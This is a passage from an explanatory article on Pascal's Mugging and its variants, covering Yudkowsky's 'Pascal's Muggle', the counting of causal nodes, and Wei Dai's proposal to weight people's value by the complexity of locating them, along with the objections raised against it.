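Soon after Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's argument in 2007, a commenter challenged it with a threat to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. Yudkowsky answered, "Congratulations, you made my brain asplode." At the time, the argument relied on the agent's uncertainty about which observer it is. If pigs cannot wonder about their place in the universe, they are not among the observers the agent might have been. One human with power over all those pigs could then be the only observer in existence, so having that power would not be improbable.

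*Pascal's Muggle* avoids the difficulty by counting causal nodes instead of observers. A causal node is any element in the network of causes and effects, so a pig contains as many nodes as a person of the same size. A random node has a tiny chance of being in a unique position to affect 3↑↑↑3 others, whether or not those others can think.

Another commenter had asked about a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as 3↑↑↑↑3 human deaths. Counting nodes covers this case if the mind is physically enormous. It does not help if one brief experience in an ordinary brain can be that bad, so the agent still needs a limit on the value of each node.

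Yudkowsky also asks what reality would have to be like for these probabilities to be accurate. His best guess is a multiverse that contains every computable universe. In this multiverse, a universe with a program of ℓ bits has a 2^(−ℓ) share of the total "reality", and that share is divided among its causal nodes. He calls this reality "magical reality fluid" to mark his confusion about it.

### Weighting people by complexity

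Wei Dai had proposed a similar division in 2007, but of value instead of probability. He gave each person a weight of 2^(−(ℓ + m)), where ℓ is the length of the program for their universe and m is the number of bits needed to locate them in it. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the people in one universe add up to at most 2^(−ℓ), however many there are. If each person's unweighted value is bounded, the total over all universes is bounded too, so Dai's proposal is a special case of bounded utility.

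It also makes the agent refuse the mugger. Suppose it takes 266 bits to locate a person in our universe, and the mugger's story adds 400 bits to the program. All his victims together then count for less than 10⁻⁴⁰ as much as one person here.

The difficulty is ethical, because a person's value depends on how easy they are to find. Dai argued that people already reason this way to some extent. With a complicated enough interpretation, you can read a mind into the movements of atoms in a rock, but nobody worries about the welfare of such minds. When Yudkowsky asked whether his value would shrink as the universe expands, Dai said it would, but that everyone else's would shrink by the same factor.

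Yudkowsky's objection about the giant arrow in orbit is harder to answer. If a program can find the arrow with 100 bits instead of 266, the value of the person it points at rises by a factor of 2¹⁶⁶, or about 10⁵⁰. Dai replied that the person's neighbours would gain too. But a neighbour who takes 10 more bits to locate from the arrow would count only about a thousandth as much as the person under it. Dai was also sceptical of his own proposal, but he argued that an agent has to discount people by some function if its expected utilities are to converge, and that the only question is which function to use.
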